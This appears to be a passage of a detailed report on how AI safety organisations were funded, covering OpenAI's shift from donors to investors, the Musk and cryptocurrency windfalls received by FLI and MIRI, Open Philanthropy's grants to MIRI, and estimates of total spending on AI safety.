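The tax filings support Altman's description. OpenAI spent an average of $7.2 million a quarter in 2017, so each of Musk's gifts would have covered about 70 per cent of a quarter's costs. At the end of the year it had $6.5 million in cash, which would have lasted less than three months at its 2017 rate of spending and about six weeks at its 2018 rate. A donor had also pledged $20 million during 2017 but had not yet paid.

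Brockman and Sutskever met Musk in early November 2017 to discuss raising more money for the charity. Musk said that he had worked hard to win over Gates, who "didn't even stop by office", and that potential donors would "run to the hills" when they heard that OpenAI needed $10 billion. But he told them to go ahead, and offered to give up some of his title if that would help attract someone else.

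The founders briefly considered an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would sell new digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says Musk agreed in mid-January 2018 that it should try to raise $10 billion this way, through a for-profit subsidiary. By the end of the month he opposed the idea, fearing a "massive loss of credibility", and the others had also lost interest. Musk resigned from the board in February.

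OpenAI set out to raise $100 million in donations in 2018 and raised just under $50 million. The Verge listed its major donors as Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation, Fidelity Charitable, Gabe Newell of the video game company Valve, Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures Foundation, Amazon Web Services, and Alameda Research. Alameda was the cryptocurrency trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who also founded the exchange FTX. Fidelity Charitable runs donor-advised funds, and Musk used Fidelity for some of his payments, so its contribution may have included money he gave for rent.

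The total probably overstates how much new money the drive raised. The 2018 tax return shows $49.9 million in donations, which closely matches Altman's figure, but $20 million of that was the pledge from 2017. If the donor made that pledge late in the year, after Brockman and Sutskever began the drive, it would be fair to include it. Otherwise, the drive raised about $30 million, and even some of that came from existing commitments such as Musk's rent.

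### From donors to investors

In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft that he planned to start a business selling hardware and services for training AI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an internal message whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an effort to gather AI talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

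In August Altman sent Musk draft terms for the new company, OpenAI LP. That December he told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. The charity ended 2018 with only $18.9 million in cash, about four months of spending at that year's rate, so Altman was presumably counting money that donors or investors had promised. Musk replied later that month that even several hundred million dollars would be too little, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

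OpenAI announced the company on 11 March 2019. The combined limit on returns to its investors and employees was more than $250 billion, and the charity would begin to share in the returns only after the company reached that limit.

Under this arrangement, Microsoft agreed that July to invest $1 billion and could receive up to $20 billion in profits. It would also build a supercomputer for OpenAI, become its only cloud computing provider, and have the exclusive right to sell one of its models for a year. The investment was more than seven times the total that donors gave from 2016 to 2021.

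### Whether OpenAI needed investors

OpenAI says it turned to investors because donations could not pay for its research. Musk's side argues that Altman and Brockman wanted to enrich themselves. KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial reported that the jury in Musk's lawsuit found he had sued too late. The verdict therefore does not settle why OpenAI turned to investors.

The founders' own estimates support OpenAI's explanation. In November 2017 Brockman thought OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, but the founders believed they would eventually need $10 billion. At the 2018 rate of donations, raising that much would have taken 200 years. Microsoft's investments reached $13 billion by 2023, nearly a hundred times what the charity had received in donations. Altman testified that OpenAI could not have built its most advanced models without the computing power that Microsoft's money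 paid for.

Musk also thought at the time that donations would fall short, which is strong evidence because it undermines his later case. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told him in January 2018 that OpenAI was "burning cash" and that its funding model could not grow enough to compete with Google. Both men worked for Tesla, which Musk hoped would absorb OpenAI, but their doubts about donations were reasonable.

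In the short term, though, OpenAI did not need billions. Donors gave $49.9 million in 2018, nearly covering the $51.5 million it spent. OpenAI might have spent more if it had raised more, but Brockman had written in November 2017 that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

The backers could also have delayed that need by keeping their promise. They had pledged $1 billion, the same amount Microsoft agreed to invest in 2019. The money would have covered 19 years of spending at the 2018 rate, although costs were rising too fast for it to last that long. Musk had said he would make up any shortfall, so he was partly responsible for the pledge's failure.

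OpenAI also did not test very thoroughly how much donors would give. It reported no fundraising expenses in 2018 and used no professional fundraisers, so Altman and Brockman did most of the work, and they were soon talking to Microsoft as well. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined OpenAI's board, may have been willing to find more money. In September 2017 Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was annoyed by the move towards a for-profit and had possibly offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a charity. This account is third-hand, and Zilis mentioned no amount.

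At the trial, Musk's lawyer pointed out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman answered that he did not believe he could get $200 billion into a nonprofit through philanthropy, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Neither comparison helps much, because Stanford has asked generations of graduates for money, while OpenAI was two years old in 2017, and Altman's figure was the recent value of the charity's stake in the company. That was twenty times what the founders had thought they needed in 2017.

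There is also good evidence that some of the founders wanted equity for themselves. Brockman asked in his private notes in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". He and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman in an email of 20 September that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and said this was why they had not objected sooner to Musk's demand for control.

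Their first choice that November was a for-profit company with suitable controls, their second was a well-funded nonprofit, and their third was to leave and start something else. Musk also wanted equity. OpenAI says he asked for a majority of the shares and told the others he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars.

Equity could also help OpenAI keep staff and raise money. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely because of pay, even though it offered some researchers several hundred thousand dollars a year. Shares would let it compete with Google without raising all the money at once. Brockman also said that wealthy people who took AGI seriously had some appetite for donating, but a "very large appetite" for investing.

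The cost of computing would therefore have led OpenAI to seek investors eventually, whatever its founders wanted for themselves. Their preference for equity better explains why they did it so soon. Brockman and Sutskever had made a for-profit company their first choice before they knew how much the 2018 fundraising drive would raise, and Altman approached Microsoft about a commercial venture only three months into that year.

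### The charity after 2019

Donors gave the charity another $33.6 million in 2019, a quarter of everything it received up to 2021. But its spending fell by 94 per cent that year as its staff moved to the new company. The return shows ordinary salaries of minus $1.3 million, presumably because the company took over some costs that the charity had already recorded. The charity kept most of the donations, so its net assets rose from $2.2 million to $30.8 million.

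OpenAI's nonprofit spent $13 million in 2020, more than four times what it raised that year. In 2021 it received $3,066 in donations and spent $1.4 million. By 2024 its spending had risen to $7.8 million, still only 15 per cent of the 2018 level.

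## One-time windfalls and how they were spent

In January 2015, eleven months before OpenAI's launch, Elon Musk announced a $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new American charity that works on large-scale dangers from technology. The gift was more than 400 times the $22,410 that FLI had spent in 2014.

A small organisation that receives a windfall can expand, but it may have to dismiss people when the money runs out. It can also save most of the money and spend a little each year, or regrant it, which means passing it on to others as grants. If the windfall is in cryptocurrency, whose price can collapse within weeks, the organisation must also decide whether to sell at once.

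### Musk's gift and the 2015 competition

Musk announced his gift after FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. He wanted it to fund a worldwide research programme on keeping AI beneficial. FLI invited researchers to compete for grants, published a document on research priorities to guide them, and planned to award $6 million of Musk's money in the first round, according to Open Philanthropy.

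FLI could hardly have spent the money on its own research, because it had no paid staff. Its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, show no salaries before 2021. Universities already employed people who could do the work. The grants also ran for a fixed time, so FLI would have no payroll to maintain once Musk's money was gone.

Almost 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 of them. The Kurzweil Library's *Future of Life Institute awards $7M to explore artificial intelligence risks* (2015) reported that $1.2 million of this came from Open Philanthropy, which leaves about $5.8 million from Musk. FLI planned to support the teams for up to three years and to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas proved most promising (Future of Life Institute, 2015).

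The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for an AI research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. It probably accounts for most of the $1.8 million that FHI's researchers won from FLI that year. The other 36 teams received about $153,000 each on average, or $51,000 a year if spread over three years, which might pay for a doctoral student but not a research group.

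One team received $136,000 to study how to keep autonomous weapons under human control. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) described others that planned to teach AI systems to infer what people want from their body language, or to build a system that could explain its decisions. AI Impacts, which later estimated the field's total spending, received $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected this to pay a part-time researcher for a year.

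Musk's $10 million does not seem to have reached FLI all at once. FLI reported $2.1 million in donations for 2015, and no more than $3.3 million in any year before 2021. Its donations from 2015 to 2018 total $10.4 million, which fits a gift paid in instalments, though some of the money may have reached researchers by another route. Before 2021, FLI never ended a year with more than $2.4 million, so it had little need to plan how to invest the gift.

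FLI's competition brought many new people into a field that MIRI and FHI had dominated. The winners came from computer science, law, policy, economics and other subjects. If they spent their $7 million evenly over three years, the grants added about $2.3 million a year, nearly half of the growth from 2014 to 2016 that AI Impacts estimated.

The number of applications is weaker evidence that academics had become interested in the subject. Researchers often apply for money that fits work they already want to do, and some of the winning topics, such as explaining an AI system's decisions, would have interested people with no particular fear of advanced AI. Some winners' willingness to defend the programme in public is better evidence. Two of them, the AI researchers Manuela Veloso and Thomas Dietterich, discussed it on American public radio with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute,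 according to the institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

### Cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI

MIRI received its first large cryptocurrency gifts in 2017, during a surge in such donations. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, was a major supporter of its fundraiser that year and gave more than $1 million in total before 2021. An anonymous investor gave $1.01 million in Ether. Together, the two donors gave about as much as MIRI spent in 2017.

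MIRI's pages are inconsistent about the anonymous investor. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) dates the $1.01 million gift to 2017 and says the same person gave much more in 2021. But MIRI's current list of its largest donors gives 2018 as the year the 2021 donor first gave, and lists "a different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor" for 2017. Either one of the dates is wrong or MIRI has confused two people. If the list is right that they are different people, each gave at least $500,000.

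MIRI's spending more than tripled between 2017 and 2020, with Open Philanthropy's grants paying for much of the growth.

In May 2021 the anonymous investor gave MIRI 3,001 MKR tokens, the largest gift in MIRI's history. MKR holders can vote on how to run MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829, or about $5,200 each.

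The donor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million of the gift each year from 2021 to 2024. The remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. MIRI compared this to a multi-year grant, but it was safer than most because MIRI already had all the money and would keep it even if the donor lost interest or ran short of funds.

On 12 May, the day before MIRI announced the MKR gift, Buterin unexpectedly gave MIRI 1,050 Ether, worth $4,378,159. The two gifts came to almost $20 million, more than three-quarters of MIRI's income that year.

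The table compares MIRI's income with its spending, in millions of dollars. American accounting rules generally require a charity to record a gift as income on receipt, even if the donor doesn't let the charity spend it until later. The third column instead counts the MKR money in the years when MIRI could first spend it.

| Year | Reported income | Income with the MKR gift spread out | Spending |
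|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 12.5 | between 5.4 and 7.7 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

MIRI's spending varied much less than its reported income. From 2019 to 2023, its highest annual spending was about 1.4 times its lowest.

Part of the reason is that MIRI had less to spend the money on. According to MIRI (2024), it began to scale back its technical research in late 2020 because it had come to think the work was progressing far too slowly, and it did not start building up its public campaign until 2023. The donor's yearly limit on spending from the MKR gift therefore probably made little difference. In 2022, MIRI's other income and the $2.5 million it could spend from that gift covered all but about $1 million of its costs, and Buterin's gift alone could have paid for the rest.

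MIRI put most of its reserves into a broad range of American and foreign stocks and bonds, which did well in 2024. It expected to end that year with $16 million, enough for just over two years of spending and slightly above its target. Without the two gifts of 2021, the same spending and other income would have left it about $4 million short, even before counting the lost investment returns. When MIRI resumed fundraising in December 2025, it expected to end the year with enough for only 15 months at its 2026 budget.

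MIRI's list of its largest donors now includes another anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2026 and is probably the person who offered $2.9 million that January. The list seems to be in descending order, and the investor comes between Buterin, who has given more than $5.4 million, and Jaan Tallinn, who has given $1.63 million. According to MIRI, this gift, the $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and the money from the December drive together roughly tripled its reserves.

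Five of the twelve donors on the list have close ties to cryptocurrency: the three anonymous investors, Buterin, and Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar currency exchange systems. MIRI has found that such donors give heavily in boom years. A charity with several of them cannot treat their gifts as independent sources of income, because a fall in cryptocurrency prices may stop them all from giving at once.

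### Selling at once or waiting

Suppose a charity receives tokens worth $15 million and plans to spend $2.5 million a year. If it sells them at once, the money lasts six years, ignoring interest and inflation. If the price halves before it sells, it receives $7.5 million, which lasts three years. If it sells half the tokens immediately and the rest after the fall, it receives $11.25 million, which lasts four and a half years. The table shows how much money is left at the end of each year, in millions of dollars, if the price halves soon after the gift.

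| End of year | Sold at once | Sold half before the fall | Sold everything after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 8.75 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 1.25 | – |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | – |
| 6 | 0 | – | – |

The charity could still make the smaller sum last six years by cutting its annual budget to $1.25 million. At $250,000 per post, that would pay for five people instead of ten.

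The price might also rise. If it is equally likely to go up or down by half, the charity would receive $15 million on average whether it waited or not. But waiting would leave it with enough money for either nine years or three, instead of six. Three more years of funding far in the future would be useful, but losing three years could mean breaking promises to staff it had already hired. A charity that pays salaries has a good reason to sell quickly, even if it can't predict the price.

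MIRI seems to have sold its MKR, a cryptocurrency. If the price had halved first, MIRI would have received about $7.8 million. Spending $2.5 million a year, it would have run out of that money early in 2024 and had nothing left for 2025.

At a return of 5 per cent a year, $15 million would cover spending of $2.5 million a year for a little over seven years, only slightly longer than the six years it would last without interest. The charity would need $50 million to spend that amount every year indefinitely.

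### Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens

FLI faced a much harder version of this problem. In May 2021 Buterin gave it an enormous quantity of Shiba Inu, a memecoin. Bordelon (2024) reported in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* that Buterin had apparently received the tokens as a gift only days before.

Buterin's tokens were worth more than $1 billion on paper, and he wanted to sell them before the bubble burst. To get at them, he phoned his stepmother in Canada and asked her to read out a 78-digit number from a piece of paper in his closet, according to a CoinDesk report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He then divided the remaining tokens equally between FLI and CryptoRelief, which used part of its share for medical facilities in India.

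FLI, which had started the year with $2.4 million, valued its tokens at $665.8 million. But nobody could have sold that many tokens at the market price, because a very large seller soon runs out of buyers at that price and has to accept less. News of a large gift can also push the price down before the charity sells anything. A commenter in *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell*, an online discussion from the time, noted that the more obscure tokens Buterin had given to other charities fell sharply as soon as people heard about the gifts.

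FLI has published the value of the gift, but its tax filings show only indirectly how much money the gift produced. The table starts with the original value and subtracts the later losses, in millions of dollars.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the tokens when FLI received them | 665.8 |
| Losses on sales of assets in 2021 | −123.6 |
| Losses on sales of assets in 2022 | −90.0 |
| Further fall in net assets in 2022 | −60.8 |
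| Remainder | 391.4 |

The further fall is the part of the drop in FLI's net assets that its reported income and spending do not explain. It was probably a decline in the value of assets FLI had not yet sold. On this estimate, FLI had about $390 million, or 59 per cent of the original value, to spend, grant or save.

The tokens may have sold for more, because FLI could have put some of the proceeds into other investments that then lost value in 2022, a bad year for both shares and cryptocurrency. If all of FLI's 2022 losses came from such investments, the tokens brought in about $542 million. Even then, the widely reported figure of more than $660 million overstates what FLI received by well over $100 million.

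### From a windfall to an endowment

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment, a fund that a charity invests and tries to preserve, spending mainly the returns. But most of the money is no longer in FLI's own accounts. According to its *2023 financial statement*, FLI gave $372.7 million to other charities in 2022, and its net assets fell from $537 million to $12 million. FLI's spokesperson told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the gift had gone to a donor-advised fund and to other nonprofits that mainly manage assets.

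The Future of Life Institute (FLI) established the Lightcone Foundation with $162.6 million, according to *Future of Life Institute*, Kindora's summary of FLI's grants. Lightcone ended 2022 with $147.7 million, according to the tax data on Siviq. FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board.

The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 record $45.2 million in grants from Lightcone, 99 per cent of FLI's income. FLI's balance sheet alone might suggest it was close to collapse, because it had only $2.9 million in cash at the end of that year, enough for about three weeks at its 2025 rate of spending.

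The arrangement also affects FLI's tax status. The auditors classify it as a supporting organisation under US tax law. Such organisations qualify as public charities through their ties to other charities and do not need to pass the public support test. FLI can therefore depend on one source of funding without needing thousands of small donors.

Buterin's gift was unconditional, so he has not required FLI or its sister charities to preserve the capital. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, nearly 12 per cent of the estimated $390 million. A 5 per cent return on that sum would provide less than $20 million a year. The investments may have grown considerably since 2022, but unless they keep earning very high returns, FLI cannot spend at this rate forever.

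FLI gives much of the money to other organisations, as it did with Musk's gift. In 2025 it granted $26.7 million to other charities. But it also used Buterin's gift to expand its own organisation, and its payroll grew from about $191,000 in 2021 to $5 million in 2025. In 2024 FLI was planning to start three to five new organisations a year through a sister charity, the Future of Life Foundation.

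### Other donors and accountability

A windfall might lead other donors to think that an organisation no longer needs their money. It might also let the organisation stop fundraising, in which case it would no longer have to explain to donors why it deserves their support.

Other donations to FLI fell after 2021. FLI received about $482,000 in donations in 2020 but less than $22,000 in 2022. In 2025, donors other than Lightcone gave at most about $37,000. The auditors found that FLI did no fundraising that year, although FLI's *Finances* describes its fundraising as "limited". FLI hardly needed these donors' money, and it is unclear from these figures whether they lost interest or FLI stopped asking them.

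MIRI's pause in fundraising after 2019 probably cost it fairly little. Five more drives like the one in 2018 would have brought in about $4.8 million, much less than the $20 million it received in cryptocurrency in 2021. The actual loss was probably smaller, since some people may have given without a fundraiser. The pause may have helped AI safety as a whole, because MIRI's usual donors were free to support organisations that needed the money more.

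There is also little sign that the pause drove away an unusual number of donors. About 155 earlier donors gave again in December 2025. Even if all of them had taken part in the 2018 drive, more than half of that drive's 348 donors did not return. But over seven years, a loss of 2 per cent a month, as in the earlier example of monthly giving, would have left only about 64 of the 348. MIRI's change of strategy could also explain some of the departures.

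The evidence on accountability is less favourable to MIRI. In December 2024 it published a short update inviting donations, but said it had no urgent need for them. A reader complained that the update contained "barely any details" of what MIRI had done that year. A member of its communications team agreed that it was light on details, and said it was reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper appeal. A year later, when it needed $6 million, MIRI gave a long account of its book, its policy work and its hiring plans. It published audited accounts throughout, but these do not assess the quality of its work.

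The reserves also let MIRI abandon a research programme it thought was failing before it knew whether its earlier donors would fund the new campaign. If it had needed their money every year, it would have had to persuade them first or continue research it no longer believed in. Whether that freedom was good depends largely on whether MIRI's new judgement was better than its donors' would have been.

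FLI has used its financial independence to refuse donations from governments, large technology companies and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Its *Finances* page specifically rules out donations from SpaceXAI, the company of its first major donor, Musk. FLI also says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

FLI's independence from donors leaves fewer outsiders with any power over it. Lightcone could in principle withhold its grants, but the two charities share a director. Outsiders' lack of power matters more because FLI tries to influence laws, and it spent $180,000 on lobbying the US Congress in 2023. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher who doubts that advanced AI threatens human survival, told Bordelon that she worried about how much influence such groups have over officials who do not understand the technology well. FLI's spokesperson replied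 that its efforts were modest compared with what large technology companies spend on opposing regulation.

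## Foundation grants and reliance on one large funder

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $14.6 million, about nine times what the Thiel Foundation has given in total. Open Philanthropy employed staff to assess charities and published both its reasons for funding MIRI and its doubts. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director when the grants began, had advised donors four years earlier not to give to MIRI.

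### Karnofsky's case against MIRI

GiveWell (2010) wrote on its blog that advanced AI carried enormous risks, but that MIRI was not a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky (2012) explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a LessWrong post from May 2012, where he raised three main objections to MIRI's argument for its own work.

He asked readers to imagine that MIRI had built an extremely powerful AI and had a formal argument, checked by a hundred highly qualified experts, that its goals were good for people. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because the argument might rest on a faulty definition of safety, the AI might have a false picture of the world, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

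Karnofsky also thought MIRI was wrong to assume that such an AI would be an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. Most software is a tool. Google Maps compares possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would make the same comparison and then drive the car. He thought an advanced AI that worked as a tool could be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, and could help researchers design a safe agent later.

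His third objection was that less advanced AI tools might change the world so much in the meantime that MIRI's theories would no longer apply. He compared some of its work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He concluded that MIRI would most likely have no effect on the risk of human extinction, and that if it did have an effect, it would increase the risk.

Karnofsky also had many doubts about MIRI as an organisation. It published little, and its staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI theory. They also appeared to believe that they were unusually rational, without the achievements to show it. To him, the 2009 theft suggested a serious failure in hiring or financial controls. He also questioned whether MIRI's best-known supporters agreed with it. After watching Thiel speak, he suspected that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general and might be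 supporting MIRI for its conference. Thiel's later complaints about MIRI suggest that Karnofsky had understood him well.

Karnofsky advised people who wanted to reduce risks from AI to put their money in a donor-advised fund reserved for that purpose. He thought this would do more for MIRI's mission than donating to MIRI, because it would give the organisation a reason to improve.

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones that MIRI had not answered clearly in writing. In a longer reply, he defended the main argument. He wrote that tools could also cause havoc, so people would need AI safety experts whichever kind of system they built. He added that agents were more powerful, so even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh might build an agent, as AI companies later did.

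Muehlhauser said that MIRI had focused on attracting supporters because a proper research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year. He also said that MIRI had won court judgments against two people for the full amount of the theft, but had recovered only several thousand dollars by then.

Karnofsky's essay became the most-upvoted article in LessWrong's history, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*. The essay does not seem to have cost MIRI much money. Donations doubled between 2011 and 2013, and one reader gave $3,000 in response to Muehlhauser's reply. MIRI might have raised more without the criticism, but most of its donors evidently did not follow Karnofsky's advice.

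Karnofsky stayed in touch with MIRI, and in October 2013 he asked its leaders who was working on what, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Yudkowsky said he needed to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps by posting a first draft on Facebook. By then MIRI had sold its conference and turned mainly to technical research, which gave outsiders work they could assess.

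### The review of 2016

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016, the year after Thiel apparently made his last donations to the field, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

To decide whether to fund MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent five, all from its highly theoretical "Agent Foundations" programme. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to check. For example, someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi might give each possible digit a one-in-ten chance.

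Four technical advisers, including the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, reviewed MIRI's work, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer who had previously worked at FHI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans. Open Philanthropy asked mainly for work by MIRI's newer staff, partly because the field was so small that Christiano might have collaborated on older papers.

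The reviewers found most of the work technically difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they discussed the work at much greater length, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against the research, but outsiders also had no quick way to tell whether MIRI was succeeding, which had been one of Karnofsky's complaints. The sceptics' judgement has held up fairly well. Deep learning produced today's most capable AI systems, and MIRI itself later decided that its technical research was progressing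 too slowly.

Open Philanthropy still recommended a $500,000 grant, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and few other people were working full-time on a problem it considered outstandingly important. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on how to give AI the right goals, and to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they spent on the review.

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, the amount MIRI would have needed to expand its core staff as fast as possible. It chose $500,000 as the clearest way to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but didn't endorse it strongly enough to meet all its needs. The amount was also similar to what it expected to give good academic researchers. MIRI (2016) said the grant was its largest so far, but its plan to double its research team still depended on other donors.

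### How Open Philanthropy came to pay half of MIRI's costs

Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years. Instead, in October 2017, it awarded $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before.

The main reason was a single review, in which a leading machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety wrote very positively about "logical induction", MIRI's new approach to logical uncertainty. Logical induction was one of the five results from 2016, but the outside reviewers had not seen it then because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential.

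Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now had better evidence that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One enthusiastic reviewer is a better reason to back a long shot than to expect success, especially when few other people are trying anything similar. Open Philanthropy also worried less about appearing to favour MIRI, because it had since made several other grants in the field.

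Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's annual budget. A target like this works like a matching offer, because if MIRI raised another $500,000 elsewhere and added it to its budget, Open Philanthropy would have to give another $500,000 to keep its share at half. But the three-year award was a fixed sum, so MIRI could not rely on an increase until the next grant.

From 2019 a committee set the amounts, as described in Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*. Staff and outside advisers read material from several large grantees, discussed it, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes, which gave considerable weight to one person's enthusiasm. If three members voted to give a charity $1 million and a fourth voted for $5 million, the charity would receive $2 million, twice what most of the committee wanted.

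The committee's votes led to a two-year grant of $2.65 million in 2019, including money that Open Philanthropy added that November, and a two-year grant of $7.7 million in 2020.

The 2020 grant was meant to include $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with him, but other funders covered his part and MIRI received the full amount (MIRI 2020). The main funders' original share was $6.24 million, the figure in Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*. MIRI had also expected $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a smaller funder, but received $300,000.

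The table shows estimates of Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's costs, in millions of dollars. The first grant is counted entirely in 2016, and the 2017 grant is assumed to have been paid in three equal parts from 2017 to 2019. The 2020 figure is MIRI's own average for 2020 and 2021.

| Year | From Open Philanthropy | MIRI's spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 28% |
| 2017 | 1.25 | 2.1 | 60% |
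| 2018 | 1.25 | 3.7 | 34% |
| 2019 | 2.84 | 6.1 | 47% |
| 2020 | 4.38 | 7.7 | 57% |

Open Philanthropy's money came to about 48 per cent of MIRI's spending over the five years, very close to the target. MIRI expected the share to be about 60 per cent in 2020 and 2021.

Open Philanthropy admitted it was not vetting or overseeing these grantees as closely as it would have liked. It also thought individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated the grantees. A donor who gave to MIRI in 2019 because Open Philanthropy did so was partly relying on the averaged opinions of a small group of people close to the movement. Open Philanthropy disbanded the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two of its own teams.

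### Estimates for the whole field

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI rose as part of a much larger expansion. In February 2017, AI Impacts published the first detailed estimates of the field's spending, by Sebastian Farquhar. He added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and counted money when they spent it. For companies, he estimated how many researchers worked on safety and assumed that each cost $300,000 a year. He forecast total spending of $10.5 million for 2017, but called this "a very loose guess".

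Some of the growth came from new university centres, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Jaan Tallinn had also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Farquhar warned that many existing academic grants would end in 2018, which might leave a gap.

These centres diversified the research more than the funding. Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley centre $11 million over five years in 2021, according to Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. McAleese thought most of the academic groups he listed depended on Open Philanthropy and similar funders. Open Philanthropy even provided a quarter of the money for the US National Science Foundation's $20 million AI safety programme for 2023 and 2024.

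McAleese also collected earlier estimates. The careers charity 80,000 Hours put spending by effective altruists at about $40 million in 2019, using Open Philanthropy's grants database. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

For later years, McAleese added up grants from the main funders' databases. This method misses many small donors, and it counts a five-year grant entirely in the year it was awarded. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants, $4.3 million. Open Philanthropy's share of these grants was 57 per cent.

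Its share falls to about 41 per cent if the total includes the $32 million that McAleese estimated four AI companies spent on their own safety teams. He got that figure by multiplying the estimated number of safety staff by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover other costs. The true figure could have been from $19 million to $54 million.

McAleese puts AI safety funding in 2024 at $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from SFF and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy's share of that total is 79 per cent, but this is probably too high because McAleese found only $19.9 million in SFF grants for all causes that year, whereas SFF now reports $41 million. If the same proportion of the larger sum went to AI safety, Open Philanthropy's share was about 67 per cent.

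The latest estimate covers 2025 and comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund, a platform for funding public projects, gives figures that add up to about $566 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied $409 million of this, or 72 per cent.

McAleese's and Manifund's figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show that AI safety funding grew sevenfold in a year. Manifund covers more funders and counts some money twice because one fund gave it to another. Coefficient's figure also includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, without which its share would be about 67 per cent. But Coefficient has said that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, so much of the increase was probably real.

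### The FTX Future Fund

For a few months in 2022, the field seemed to have a second very large funder. The FTX Future Fund opened that February with backing from FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. McAleese estimates that it had awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. At that rate, it would have given the field more in a year than Open Philanthropy did in 2023.

The Future Fund promised $5 million to the research organisation Ought to build Elicit, an AI research assistant. It also promised $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, for work on alignment theory, and $250,000 to AI Impacts for a survey about when AI might outperform people. The fund accepted about 4 per cent of applications.

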